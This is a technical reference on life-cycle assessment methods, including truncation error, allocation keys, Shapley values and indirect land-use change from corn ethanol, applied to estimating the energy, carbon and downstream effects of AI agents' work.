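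That average spending pattern also includes inputs the analyst has already counted and now has to remove. Hagenaars and colleagues reviewed 114 hybrid studies and found that only 41 percent considered the risk of double counting. Uncertain prices also make the estimates less reliable. In one beef study they cite, uncertainty about the price of beef accounted for 20 percent of the variance in total impacts and 95 percent of the variance in ozone depletion.

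### How large the error is

Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories*, found that the truncation error varies with the product and can be around 50 percent. Lenzen's chapter *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* uses Australian energy data to explain how such a figure arises. It takes the full sum of the series as the true total and checks how much of it an analyst would find by stopping at each tier. Stopping after the second tier, which means following about 10,000 supply chains, captures only 50 to 80 percent of the energy for most products. The third tier adds about three-quarters as much as the second did. Electricity generation is an exception, with acceptable coverage after the first 100 suppliers. Because coverage differs between products, an analyst who compares a plastic bottle with a glass one may miss more of one than of the other, even when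 stopping at the same tier for both.

The true total in this test is itself an estimate. Lenzen simulated errors in the tables and found that the totals were uncertain by about 10 to 20 percent, although most individual entries were uncertain by 20 to 80 percent. The totals are less uncertain because random errors largely cancel when the series adds up many entries. But the simulation left out one possible source of errors that all run in the same direction and so wouldn't cancel. In the tables, $100 of electricity counts as the same amount of energy whether an aluminium smelter or a travel agency buys it, and Lenzen lacked the price data to estimate how large the resulting error is.

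In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) applied several truncation models to the same input-output data and varied the cut-off. The estimated truncation error changed significantly with the choice of model and with gaps in the process databases, such as missing service industries. Making the cut-off stricter had only a limited effect, and no cut-off can bring in a service that the database doesn't contain.

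*Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* (Agez, Wood and colleagues, 2020) tried to complete an entire database. It filled gaps in ecoinvent, a widely used database of production processes, with data from EXIOBASE, a set of input-output tables for the world economy. Climate scores rose by a median of 7 percent and an average of 14 percent. The increases ranged from zero to eleven times the original score, but fewer than 1 percent of processes had increases above 200 percent. Travel agencies and related transport services were the largest omission, followed by business services.

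These figures probably understate the gap. To avoid double counting, the software adds nothing from a product group if the original inventory already lists any input from that group, even if the listed amount is too small. For example, if the inventory for a steel pipe includes hydroelectricity, the software adds no electricity from coal, on the assumption that the inventory already covers the pipe's electricity.

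In a follow-up, *Correcting remaining truncations in hybrid life cycle assessment database compilation*, Agez, Muller and colleagues (2022) added machinery and buildings to the inputs and looked at 13 kinds of impact. The median increase was between 6 and 50 percent for ten of them, but 202 percent for land occupation, so the typical land score roughly tripled. This is probably because most companies pay for hotels and restaurants, which the database leaves out, and growing the food they serve takes land. Some individual scores rose by thousands of percent, and Agez and colleagues accept that the automated method fails for those processes.

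Percentages from different studies aren't always comparable, because they don't all have the same base. Lenzen's 50 percent is a share of the true total. Correcting for it would double the score, which Agez and colleagues would report as a 100 percent rise. Percentages can also make a small gap look serious. According to Hagenaars and colleagues, completing ecoinvent raised the emissions of solar electricity by 26 percent and those of gas electricity by 1 percent. But Agez and colleagues found that renewable and fossil sources gained about the same number of grams per kilowatt-hour. The solar percentage is larger mainly because solar starts from a much smaller figure, and its advantage over gas in grams hardly changes.

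An error of 50 percent now looks too high as a general rule for climate scores calculated from a large modern database. It remains plausible for services, and when analysts collect their own data and stop after a tier or two.

### The popcorn dispute

A more complete figure can be less accurate. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017) show this in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, using an invented economy that produces corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn. Because they invented it, they know the true figure is 3.55 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of popcorn.

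An analyst who has no data on corn and leaves it out gets a total of 2.36 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about 34 percent too low. The analyst could fill the gap from an input-output table that merges corn and wheat into one agriculture sector. Growing a dollar's worth of corn directly emits 1 kilogram, growing a dollar's worth of wheat emits 5, and the sector average is 3.3. That average includes emissions from wheat, although popcorn contains none. With suppliers' emissions included, the estimate for half a kilogram of corn becomes about 3.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide instead of 1.2. The new total is 5.87 kilograms, which is 65 percent too high, so filling the gap almost doubles the error.

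The result depends on how different the merged products are. When Yang and colleagues lowered wheat's emissions to the level of corn's, the hybrid figure became the more accurate one.

Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, reply that real economies don't look like the popcorn economy. Their main evidence is the dominant eigenvalue, which is 0.12 in that economy but ranges from 0.39 for Rwanda to 0.82 for Italy in the national tables they collected. A bicycle factory they modelled with six ecoinvent processes has a value of 0.72. The table below uses the one-product formula to show what such values imply.

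| Dominant eigenvalue | Missed if only the product itself counts | Missed after one tier of suppliers | Missed after two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (popcorn economy) | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.39 (Rwanda, 2011) | 39% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.67 (China, 2005) | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 0.82 (Italy, 2011) | 82% | 67% | 55% |

These percentages are only a guide, because the true share also depends on which tiers emit the most. Pomponi and Lenzen note that services are easy to overlook, citing Suh's finding that services directly produced 5 percent of US emissions but accounted for 38 percent of the life-cycle emissions of what Americans consume.

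Their version of the popcorn economy is less convincing. They doubled some energy inputs, had corn farmers use 25 times as much machinery, and ran the energy system largely on corn. The truncation error rose to 70.8 percent, just above the 70.0 percent error from merging corn and wheat. But the accepted manuscript also gives the underlying totals as 2.35 kilograms with the truncated boundary and 15.93 with the merged sectors, against a true value of 8.78. These imply errors of 73 and 81 percent, which would reverse the ranking. At the prices in the example, growing $2 worth of corn would also take $2.90 worth of machinery and energy, so the farmers would lose money.

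The eigenvalue also describes how much an analyst loses by stopping at a given tier, which is a little different from the error in dispute. Yang and colleagues removed a single process and lost 34 percent, in an economy whose tiers shrink almost at once. Pomponi and Lenzen do establish that supply chains in real economies are long. Whether a sector average can adequately replace the missing part depends on the product, and the two sides agree on this more than their titles suggest. Pomponi and Lenzen themselves show that making the emissions of corn and wheat more similar cuts the merging error from 64 to 25 percent.

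Yang and Heijungs later questioned whether completeness is the right goal. Process data and input-output tables both assume that doubling output doubles the inputs, and neither accounts for price responses or supply shortages. Hagenaars and colleagues report that Yang and Heijungs would rather add models that can represent these effects than keep extending a linear account. Pomponi and Lenzen partly agree, since they claim accuracy only for a static picture of the economy, not for predictions of what a decision will change. Completeness remains a sensible goal for estimating an agent's share of existing burdens, but it matters much less for predicting what one more task will cause.

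### What an agent buys

From here on, the application to agents is this reference's own argument. An agent's purchases start the same kind of chain. The agent pays for a web search, the search company pays for servers and electricity, and the server maker pays for chips. Each seller has to cover its costs in the long run, so each tier of spending is smaller than the one before, and an owner who knows the first tier can estimate the rest.

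The series matters for caps on energy, carbon or other companies' tokens, because the invoice doesn't show how much of these was used. The estimate isn't necessary for a spending cap, because the price of the search already includes the suppliers' costs.

For hardware, process data already cover stages far upstream. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), which covers Google's equipment, counts raw material extraction, component manufacturing, shipping, data centre construction and disposal. Purchased services are harder to estimate because an owner who knows only the price has to use a sector average, and so has the same problem as the popcorn analyst. Llopis-Garcia's spending-based estimates, for example, were up to about twelve times the physical ones.

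Any figure more than twice the true value is further from the truth than zero. If Llopis-Garcia's physical estimates are about right, the sector average for a paid AI tool is often that far off, and an owner would do better to leave the tool out of the account. But the physical estimates may well be too low, in which case the average is less misleading than it looks. Counting the tool as zero under a cap meant to halt a run also lets the agent use it without limit.

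In a 2022 study, Agez and colleagues avoided the price problem for 982 processes with missing or unreliable prices by scaling from a physical quantity instead. For instance, they could estimate the services that go into a house from the amount of cement in it rather than its price. An agent's owner could similarly use running time. If a paid tool takes three times as long to answer as a comparable tool on the owner's own machines, a reasonable first guess is that it uses three times as much energy.

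Convergence is less certain when agents give work to each other, because agents don't have to cover their costs. If every 1,000 tokens of an agent's own work lead to 400 tokens of work by the agents it calls, and that work leads to more in the same proportion, the coefficient is 0.4 and the total converges to about 1,667 tokens. In the $47,000 loop, each message led to one reply, so the coefficient was 1 and the number of messages kept growing until somebody switched the system off.

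### What an agent sets off

Effects can also spread from the agent to other people. The downstream part of a product LCA usually ends when somebody scraps the product, but a message or a piece of code has no such end point, and its effects can grow with each step.

Suppose an agent sends a message to one person, and each recipient passes it on to an average of 1.2 others a day later. After *n* days, the total number of recipients is 1 + 1.2 + 1.2² + … + 1.2ⁿ = (1.2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 0.2. The table compares this with a message that each recipient passes on to an average of 0.8 others.

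| Days counted | Recipients at 0.8 per step | Recipients at 1.2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 32 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 225 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 1,419 |

When *a* is 0.8, an accountant who stops after ten days misses less than a tenth of the total. When it is 1.2, the total grows without limit, so the figure depends on when the accountant stops counting. Two accountants with the same records, one counting ten days and the other thirty, would get figures that differ by a factor of 44. For comparison, choosing twenty years instead of a hundred changes the weight given to methane by a factor of about three. The formula used upstream, 1 / (1 − *a*), fails here but still returns a number, minus five recipients. In a program that handles many products at once, that error could go unnoticed inside a larger sum.

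In reality, the message eventually runs out of new people to reach. Suppose it circulates in a company of 10,000 where anyone may send it to anyone. People forward it only the first time they receive it, each to a random number of colleagues that follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.2. About 69 percent of such messages die out early. The rest reach roughly 3,100 people each before dying out, because more and more forwards go to people who have already seen them. The account then has a final total, but it depends on the size of the company and on luck, even though the agent did the same thing whether the message died out early or spread.

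Even when the series converges, the estimate becomes more sensitive to errors in the coefficient as the coefficient approaches 1. A coefficient of 0.4 gives a total of 1.67, and an error of up to 0.05 in either direction puts the total between 1.54 and 1.82. A coefficient of 0.9 gives a total of 10, and the same error puts it between 6.7 and 20.

Researchers who study how information spreads call this coefficient the reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. *The COVID-19 social media infodemic* applies it to people who start posting about a topic after seeing others do so, with exponential growth expected above 1. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, from reshared images to the Ice Bucket Challenge, and found a reproduction number of about 1.8 in all of them. Because the study picked cascades that had already become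 huge, it shows that reproduction numbers above 1 occur, but not how often. *Online Social Network Analysis* (2015), a survey of the research, reports that most cascades are shallow and reach few users.

The effects of most messages also seem to fade in networks of AI agents. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, most threads attract either few replies or many direct replies to the first post, and long chains of replies are rare, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026). In *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts there. Negative posts drew more replies than others, but the replies were mostly neutral. These results may not apply to agents at work, and nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents on Moltbook are, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*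 (2026).

An owner can therefore expect nearly all of an agent's messages to fade. An impact budget exists largely to account for the few that keep spreading, and the first few steps don't reliably identify them. *Affinity Paths and Information Diffusion in Social Networks* (2011) tracked viral marketing messages and found that people further from the original sender were more likely to pass them on, so a coefficient measured among the first recipients would have been too low.

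Discounting gives a finite answer without a fixed time limit. If the accountant gives each step 80 percent of the weight of the one before, the effective coefficient falls from 1.2 to 0.96 and the total is 25 recipients. At 70 percent, the total is 6.25. The records give no reason to prefer either rate, so the owner has to choose one in advance, just as with a time limit.

The mail log records exactly how many people an agent writes to directly, so an owner can cap that number and two accountants will agree on it. Upstream, a count like this could be multiplied by a factor such as 1.67 to estimate the total. No single factor works downstream, because the same ten emails might lead to fifty readers or several thousand.

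## Dividing shared resources among tasks and agents

An owner can count the emails an agent sends because the log records the sender, but agents share many of the resources they use. All the agents in a company may run on one model, which was trained once. They may also re-read the same cached text, call the same paid search tool and use the same servers, which stay on even when nobody needs them. These burdens have to be allocated, just as the transmitter's emissions did in the radio example.

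### The order of preference in ISO 14044

ISO 14044 sets out three steps, and an analyst moves to the next one only when the previous one fails:

1. Avoid dividing. The analyst either splits the shared process into parts that each serve one product, or widens the system so that the result covers all the products together.
2. Divide by a physical relation, following how inputs and emissions change when the quantity of each product changes.
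3. Divide by some other relation, such as the money each product earns.

If a shared search tool charges per call and logs the caller, the owner can split the bill exactly. A flat monthly subscription can't be split that way, but the owner can widen the account to cover the whole team of agents and set one budget for it. If the owner still wants a figure for each agent, they can split the fee by a physical measure of use, such as the computing time each agent's searches take. If there isn't one, they have to use something like the value of each agent's work.

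The order of preference among allocation methods is open to some dispute. In a note in *BS EN ISO 14044* (2020), the British edition of the standard, the UK committee warns that readers could interpret a new annex on allocation as ranking the methods differently from the main text, and advises following the main text in case of doubt.

### Gold and copper from one mine

*Gold from copper mining as a case study for allocation* (Fritz and Schmidt, 2025) applies each step to Kevitsa, a Finnish mine whose ore yields copper, nickel, cobalt, platinum, palladium and gold. Mining and refining these metals emits about 250,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year and produces 19,000 tonnes of copper, 650 kilograms of gold and varying amounts of the rest.

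Splitting the process helps only a little. Copper leaves the refinery before the last steps of gold production, so it needn't be assigned the emissions from those steps, but all the metals share the digging and crushing. Widening the system gives one figure for six metals together, in proportions that no other mine produces. Practitioners often respond by subtracting the emissions of mines that produce only the unwanted metals. Fritz and Schmidt searched a commercial database for such mines and found none for platinum or palladium. There is also no physical relation to use for dividing the shared emissions, because crushing a tonne of rock takes the same energy whatever metals it contains.

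That leaves step three, and its two most common keys give very different results.

| Key | Copper, kg CO₂e per kg | Gold, kg CO₂e per kg | Copper's share of the total | Gold's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 8.1 | 8.9 | 63% | 0.0023% |
| Revenue | 3.6 | 26,000 | 28% | 6.9% |

The choice of allocation key changes the figure for gold by a factor of about 2,900. Critics of the revenue key object that prices fluctuate, but Fritz and Schmidt found that the ratio of copper to gold prices varied by about 40 percent once they averaged prices over ten years, far less than the difference between keys.

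Fritz and Schmidt favour the revenue key because the mine exists to make money. They also point out that the mass key implicitly depends on prices. The mine's main mineral is more than half iron, yet the iron is assigned no emissions because nobody sells it. Mines that produce only gold average 33,000 kilograms of emissions per kilogram of gold, close to the revenue-based figure. This makes the revenue key seem more sensible but doesn't prove it right, because no measurement at Kevitsa could show how much of the crushing was "for" the gold.

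### One training run, two products

A training run resembles the crushed rock. Its emissions are the same whether the model later answers a thousand questions or a trillion, so no physical relation determines how to divide them among uses. In an invented example, training a model emits 1,000 tonnes, and the model serves two products over its life, a chat assistant and a coding agent. The agent re-reads long cached conversations, so it uses many tokens that take little compute to process and are sold at a low price.

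| Key | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Training share, chat | Training share, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion | 200 t | 800 t |
| Revenue | $30 million | $20 million | 600 t | 400 t |
| Computing time | 400,000 hours | 600,000 hours | 400 t | 600 t |

For a coding task of one million tokens, the training share is 100 grams when allocated by tokens, 50 grams by revenue and 75 grams by computing time. Each of these allocation keys distributes exactly 1,000 tonnes in total, and two accountants who use the same key will get the same result.

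The three keys differ in what can change a product's share. If the provider cuts the price of the coding agent and the agent's revenue falls to $10 million, its share under the revenue key drops from 400 to 250 tonnes, although the computers do the same work. The token key counts a re-read token the same as a newly written one. Computing time avoids both problems and is probably the best of the three for comparing products on the same hardware, but a customer who rents the model can't see that figure.

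Widening the system, the option preferred in step one, would mean reporting both products together. This suits the provider but gives the coding agent's owner no separate figure for the agent. Subtracting the emissions of training a chat-only model would require an emissions figure for a model that nobody trained.

### How published studies spread training over use

Some published figures avoid the problem by leaving training out. According to Llopis-Garcia, these include Google's figure per prompt and Mistral's figure per response.

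Fernandez and colleagues divide the resources used in training by the number of inferences over a model's lifetime, and apply this formula to OLMo 2 7B, a small open model. The total per inference depends heavily on the assumed number of lifetime inferences unless that number is at least tens of billions. Below that level, the total depends more on the forecast of use than on any measurement of the model's efficiency.

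Llopis-Garcia divides the final training runs by tokens instead:

training share per token = emissions of the final runs / (days in service × tokens served per day)

Final training runs make up about 10 to 23 percent of the computing that developers use for research and development, according to the reconstructions Llopis-Garcia cites. The rest includes failed experiments and models that developers never released. Replacing the training share with Llopis-Garcia's separate figure for all development raises the total for a mid-sized model by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9.

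Other recent methods make different choices. Llopis-Garcia reports that Bistline and colleagues (2026) list training separately, at 0.1 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per million tokens. That is about two and a half times Llopis-Garcia's entire figure for a mid-sized model, which is 0.039 kilograms including electricity and hardware. The two estimates may be for different models, but a gap this large means that a training share is meaningful only alongside the method that produced it. Llopis-Garcia also cites a review by Kim and colleagues (2026) that describes spreading training over expected use as only one possible approach.

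All these methods rely on a forecast of use, and if the forecast is wrong, the users' shares don't add up to the total. In the example above, the provider might assign users 100 grams of emissions per million tokens because it expects the model to serve 10 trillion tokens. If it retires the model after 4 trillion, it will have assigned only 400 of the 1,000 tonnes that the training run emitted. If the model serves 20 trillion, the provider will have assigned 2,000 tonnes.

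### Making the shares add up

ISO 14044 requires the shares of a divided process to sum to what the process consumed and emitted before the division. If they don't, some of that consumption or those emissions have been counted twice or left out.

This can happen even if everyone uses a reasonable key. If the chat team in the example divides the training run by tokens and the coding team divides it by revenue, they report 200 and 400 tonnes, and 400 tonnes go unreported. If they swap keys, they report 600 and 800, and 400 tonnes are counted twice. In the first case, each team has chosen the key that gives it the lower figure, and an auditor who looked at only one team would find no error.

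The same burden can also be counted twice within one account. Llopis-Garcia drops the training share whenever the development line is included, because that line already contains the final runs. Similarly, a customer who rents a server by the hour shouldn't also count the tokens the server processed in those hours.

A provider can ensure that its customers' shares add up to its total by dividing that total among them. Google Cloud's *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology* describes allocating the company's emissions in all three scopes to its customers according to their usage. But each customer's share then depends on what the others do. A customer responsible for half of a server's use is assigned half of its idle time, and would be assigned all of it if the other customers left, even if its own use stayed the same. Nobody can calculate the final shares until the reporting period ends.

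Llopis-Garcia's factors instead start from the individual token and build up to a total. A customer can apply them immediately, but customers' results may not add up to any provider's total, because no provider publishes an allocation to check them against. An agent's budget needs a figure that is available immediately. The owner can charge a fixed rate per token during the run and reconcile the charges with the real total later, as an electricity company estimates a bill and settles it after reading the meter. Any difference goes into the next period's rate instead of stopping a task halfway.

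### Cached text, idle servers and the Shapley value

Shared text raises a different difficulty, because each agent's resource use depends on who reads the text first. If ten agents read the same 9,000-token manual, the first reading requires full processing, and the other nine use the cached version. With Llopis-Garcia's weights of 0.30 for a new token and 0.05 for a cached one, the first reading counts as 2,700 units and each later one as 450, for a total of 6,750.

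Assigning each agent its own reading gives the first agent six times as much as each of the others for the same service. Assigning each agent its marginal effect, the amount the total would fall without it, gives 450 apiece, or 4,500 altogether, and leaves a third of the total unassigned. The 450 is still the correct figure for an owner deciding whether to add an eleventh agent, but it is a consequential figure and doesn't work as a share.

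One way out is to average over all the orders in which the agents could have arrived. Each agent comes first in a tenth of them, so its average cost is 0.1 × 2,700 + 0.9 × 450 = 675, and ten times 675 is 6,750. This average is the agent's Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. For any shared cost, let *v*(*S*) be the cost if only the agents in group *S* had run. The share of agent *i* among *n* agents is

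*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't contain agent *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before agent *i*, and the second is the cost agent *i* adds by joining *S*.

*Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026) lists four properties that explain why the Shapley value is considered fair. An agent that adds nothing to any group's total gets a share of zero. Agents that add the same amount to every group's total get equal shares. The shares sum to the total. If two totals are divided separately, an agent's shares of them sum to its share of the combined total. Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all four properties.

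Researchers already use the Shapley value for energy and carbon. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) divides a grid's emissions between power stations and consumers, and runs a model of the grid to find what each group would have emitted on its own. Han, Kakadia and colleagues (2025) treat the Shapley value as the correct way to divide a data centre's carbon among its users' jobs, and develop a faster way to approximate it.

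The approximation is necessary because the number of groups doubles with each additional agent. Ten agents form 1,024 groups, and fifty form more than a quadrillion. *FaasMeter* (2024), a system for measuring the energy use of small programs that cloud servers run on demand, does not compute exact values either, because that would require energy readings for every combination of programs, and a working server never runs most of those combinations.

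For idle power, however, the Shapley value is simple. The server has to be on if any program uses it, so whichever program comes first adds the whole idle load and the rest add nothing. Averaged over all possible orders, each program's share is the same, so *FaasMeter* splits idle power evenly among the programs.

Under an even split, two agents that share a server each carry half of its idle power, even if one handles 90 requests a day and the other 10. If the owner of the smaller agent reorganises it as two agents, the same work carries two of three equal shares, or 67 percent instead of 50. Dividing by requests would give 10 percent either way. The Shapley value therefore fails one of the conditions for a well-defined budget, that the figure shouldn't change when somebody describes the same work differently.

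### Ten agents and one server

When several agents cause a harm together, their marginal effects may account for none of it. Suppose ten agents with different owners each send 100 requests to a server within a minute. The server fails if it receives 500 or more in that time, so it goes down, and the outage costs $10,000. If any one agent had sent nothing, the server would still have received 900 requests and failed. Each agent's marginal effect is therefore zero, and the ten effects sum to zero, although together the agents caused the whole loss.

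Splitting the $10,000 equally gives each agent $1,000. The Shapley value, which averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join, is also $1,000. In any order, the first four agents do no harm, the fifth brings the total to 500 and crashes the server, and the last five change nothing. Each agent is fifth in a tenth of the orders, so its average contribution is a tenth of $10,000.

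The two rules give different results when the agents differ. In the right-hand columns of the table, one agent sending 400 requests replaces four of the ten agents, and the other six still send 100 each.

| Rule | Each of ten agents sending 100 | The agent sending 400 | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal effect | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal shares | $1,000 | $1,429 | $1,429 |
| In proportion to requests | $1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
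| Shapley value | $1,000 | $5,714 | $714 |

The large agent crashes the server if between one and four of the small ones have joined before it. This happens when it joins second, third, fourth or fifth of the seven agents, so its Shapley value is 4/7 of the loss.

Equal shares require someone to have already decided who belongs to the group. An eleventh agent that only used a different server would owe $909 if the list included it. The Shapley value assigns that agent zero, but it depends on treating every order of adding agents as equally likely and on working out what any group would have done on its own. Working that out is easy for a server with a known limit, but much harder if ten agents' messages together cause a customer to cancel a contract.

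The large agent's owner can also lower their Shapley bill from $5,714 to $4,000 by replacing it with four small agents that together send the same requests. Dividing the cost in proportion to requests charges the owner $4,000 either way. That rule suits this server because the requests are interchangeable. It fails when one agent deletes a database and another deletes the backup, because there is no common unit for comparing their contributions.

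### Why caps on marginal effects do not bound the total

Suppose each owner caps its agent at $500 of harm and measures harm by marginal effect. All ten agents in the original example stay within their caps while the group causes $10,000 of damage. Even a cap of zero would permit this outcome.

The measure can also be far too high. If only five agents had sent 100 requests, removing any one of them would have prevented the outage. Each would have a marginal effect of $10,000, and these would add up to $50,000 for a single $10,000 outage. Adding a sixth agent would reduce every agent's figure to zero without making the server safer, so an owner could meet the cap by running more agents.

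Caps on marginal effects bound the total when harm accelerates, meaning that an agent adds at least as much harm to a large group as to a smaller one. The marginal effects then sum to at least the total. A server that slows down more with every additional request meets this condition until it fails. After that, further requests do no additional harm, so the caps no longer guarantee a bound on the total. An owner usually can't tell in advance whether the other agents will push the server past that point.

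Equal shares and Shapley values sum to the total harm, so capping each agent's share would also cap the total. Ten caps of $500, for example, allow at most $5,000 of harm. But with four agents, each agent's Shapley value is zero. When a fifth sends its requests, the server fails and the value jumps to $2,000 each, including for agents that have already finished. No monitor watching one of those agents could have stopped it in time. The rules are useful after the event, for dividing a repair bill or pricing insurance, but they can't be used to prevent the harm.

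A convention works much better for resource budgets. The resources used for training, idle servers and cached text are the same whichever allocation key the accountants choose, and someone can meter or estimate them. If one party publishes a rate before the period starts and everyone applies it, each agent's charge is easy to check and available during the run. A poorly chosen key makes some agents look more wasteful than they are, but if the metered total is also capped, the cap still limits how much the group can use.

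The equivalent for the server is to cap the requests themselves. Limiting each of the ten agents to 49 requests a minute keeps the total at 490, but wastes capacity when only three are active. A counter at the server that refuses the five-hundredth request in any minute prevents the crash regardless of how many agents there are or who owns them. This treats all the agents as one system, and ISO 14044 recommends widening the system in this way over any division. It also means nobody has to decide whose request would have caused the crash.

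## Following effects through markets and other people

When somebody buys more of a product, suppliers may make more of it, other buyers may use less, and some people may switch to a substitute. Consequential life cycle assessment (LCA) traces these responses step by step.

### Tracing one purchase

Suppose a fuel company buys another 150 tonnes of corn to make ethanol. An attributional account assigns the company the burden of growing 150 average tonnes. A consequential account compares what happens with the purchase and without it.

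When an ethanol plant buys 150 tonnes of corn, the analyst first identifies the marginal supplier, the one whose output changes. This may not be the farm that sells the corn. If that farm already plants every field, it just sells to a different customer, and a farmer elsewhere grows the extra corn. Next, the analyst looks for products that the purchase displaces. Ethanol plants also produce distillers' grains, which farmers feed to livestock. If these grains replace a third of the corn, the market is still 100 tonnes short.

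The shortage raises the price, and the last step is to estimate how people respond. Economists describe such responses with elasticities, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price rises by 1 percent. Let *a* be the elasticity of the farmed area, *y* that of the yield per hectare, and *d* the percentage by which people cut their consumption. A price rise of *p* percent then frees or produces about *ap* percent from new land, *yp* percent from better yields and *dp* percent from lower consumption. Together these have to cover the shortage, so

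share from new land = *a* / (*a* + *y* + *d*)

With invented values of 0.2 for *a*, 0.1 for *d* and 0 for *y* (yields don't respond), 67 of the 100 tonnes come from new land and 33 from people and animals eating less. If *y* is 0.25 instead, 36 tonnes come from new land.

### Corn ethanol and the cleared land

The best-known use of this reasoning is *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008). Most earlier life-cycle studies had found that corn ethanol emits somewhat less greenhouse gas than gasoline. They counted emissions from growing the corn and from refining and burning the fuel, and credited ethanol for the carbon that corn takes from the air. They left out how farmers respond when fuel companies buy up the corn.

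Searchinger and colleagues used a model of world agriculture to estimate what would happen if the United States made 56 billion litres more ethanol a year than projected for 2016. This would divert the corn grown on 12.8 million hectares to ethanol. Corn prices would rise by 40 percent and wheat prices by 17 percent, and US corn exports would fall by 62 percent. Distillers' grains would replace about a third of the lost feed, and people would eat slightly less meat and dairy. Farmers around the world would replace most of the rest, often on land with lower yields than in the US. They would bring 10.8 million hectares into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil and 2.2 million in the US.

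The study then converted hectares into carbon emissions. It assumed that farmers in each region would clear the same mix of forest, savannah and grassland as in the 1990s, releasing all the carbon in the plants and a quarter of the carbon in the soil. Emissions averaged 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in total. Thirty years of the extra ethanol, at roughly 21 megajoules (MJ) per litre, contain about 35 trillion MJ. Dividing the emissions by this energy gives about 107 grams per MJ, close to the published figure of 104.

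| Grams of CO₂ equivalent per MJ of fuel | Gasoline | Ethanol, usual account | Ethanol with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing corn or extracting oil | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon taken up by the crop | none | −62 | −62 |
| Clearing land elsewhere | left out | left out | 104 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 92 | 74 | 177 |

One added line turns a 20 percent saving into a 93 percent increase.

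The size of that line depends on spreading the emissions from clearing over thirty years. Clearing releases most of its carbon at once, while ethanol saves 18 grams per MJ year after year. Searchinger and colleagues estimated that the savings would take 167 years to offset the release. Spread over 100 years, the same emissions would add 31 grams per MJ and leave ethanol 14 percent worse than gasoline. Over 200 years they would add about 16 grams, and ethanol would come out slightly better. The researchers chose thirty years because early cuts matter most for avoiding irreversible damage and because people expected ethanol to be a stopgap until better technology arrived, which are sensible policy reasons but not facts about land.

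Including one more step in the chain of effects can also change the answer. Brazilian sugarcane ethanol takes 4 years to offset the carbon emissions from land conversion if the cane replaces only tropical pasture. If the displaced ranchers then clear rainforest for their cattle, offsetting the emissions takes up to 45 years.

A total can also hide harm. In the model, meat consumption falls by 0.9 percent, and about half of the overall drop in meat and dairy reflects poorer diets in developing countries. Because livestock produce emissions, this drop counts as a benefit in the carbon account.

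### How far the estimates fell

*US biofuel production and policy*, which examines the effects on land in Malaysia and Indonesia, says later work showed that the 2008 figure was too high. It cites an argument by Hertel and colleagues that Searchinger and colleagues ignored market responses, limited resources and rising yields. The claim about market responses is too strong, since the 2008 model did include higher prices and lower consumption. The objection about yields is stronger, because Searchinger and colleagues let existing yield trends continue but assumed that ethanol's extra effects on yields would cancel out, with gains from better irrigation and fertiliser offset by the use of poorer land.

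*Indirect Land-Use Change*, a brief from the US research institute Resources for the Future, explains what changed in later models. In GTAP, a model of the whole world economy, a 1 percent price rise was assumed to increase yields by 0.25 percent. This is the second value of *y* in the example above, which almost halved the new land. Hertel and colleagues used GTAP in 2010 to estimate 27 grams per MJ. In later versions, farmers could also return old pasture to crops or harvest the same field twice a year, and by 2017 the estimate had fallen to 12.

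The table adds several of these estimates to the 74 grams from the usual account of ethanol. Not all the studies start from that figure, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Source of the land-use figure | Grams per MJ | Ethanol compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 | +93% |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), older regulatory figure | 29 | +12% |
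| GTAP, 2010 | 27 | +10% |
| GTAP, 2017 | 12 | −7% |
| GREET, a recent version | 3.8 to 7.5 | −15% to −11% |
| ADAGE, 2023 | −0.95 | −21% |

The EPA and GREET figures come from CStore Decisions, a trade magazine reporting on pro-ethanol comments. GREET is the life-cycle model that Searchinger and colleagues used for the rest of their account. The estimates fall on both sides of 18 grams per MJ, the point at which the answer changes sign.

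The models disagree even when they are run on the same scenarios. EPA's *Workshop on Biofuel Greenhouse Gas Modeling* describes how the agency ran common ethanol and biodiesel scenarios through five models and published the results in 2023. One of the five, another economic model called ADAGE, produced the negative figure in the table. Part of the spread comes from assumptions about which land farmers can use. *Choices in land representation materially affect modeled biofuel carbon intensity estimates* compared three versions of a single model and found that this choice was the third most influential parameter tested.

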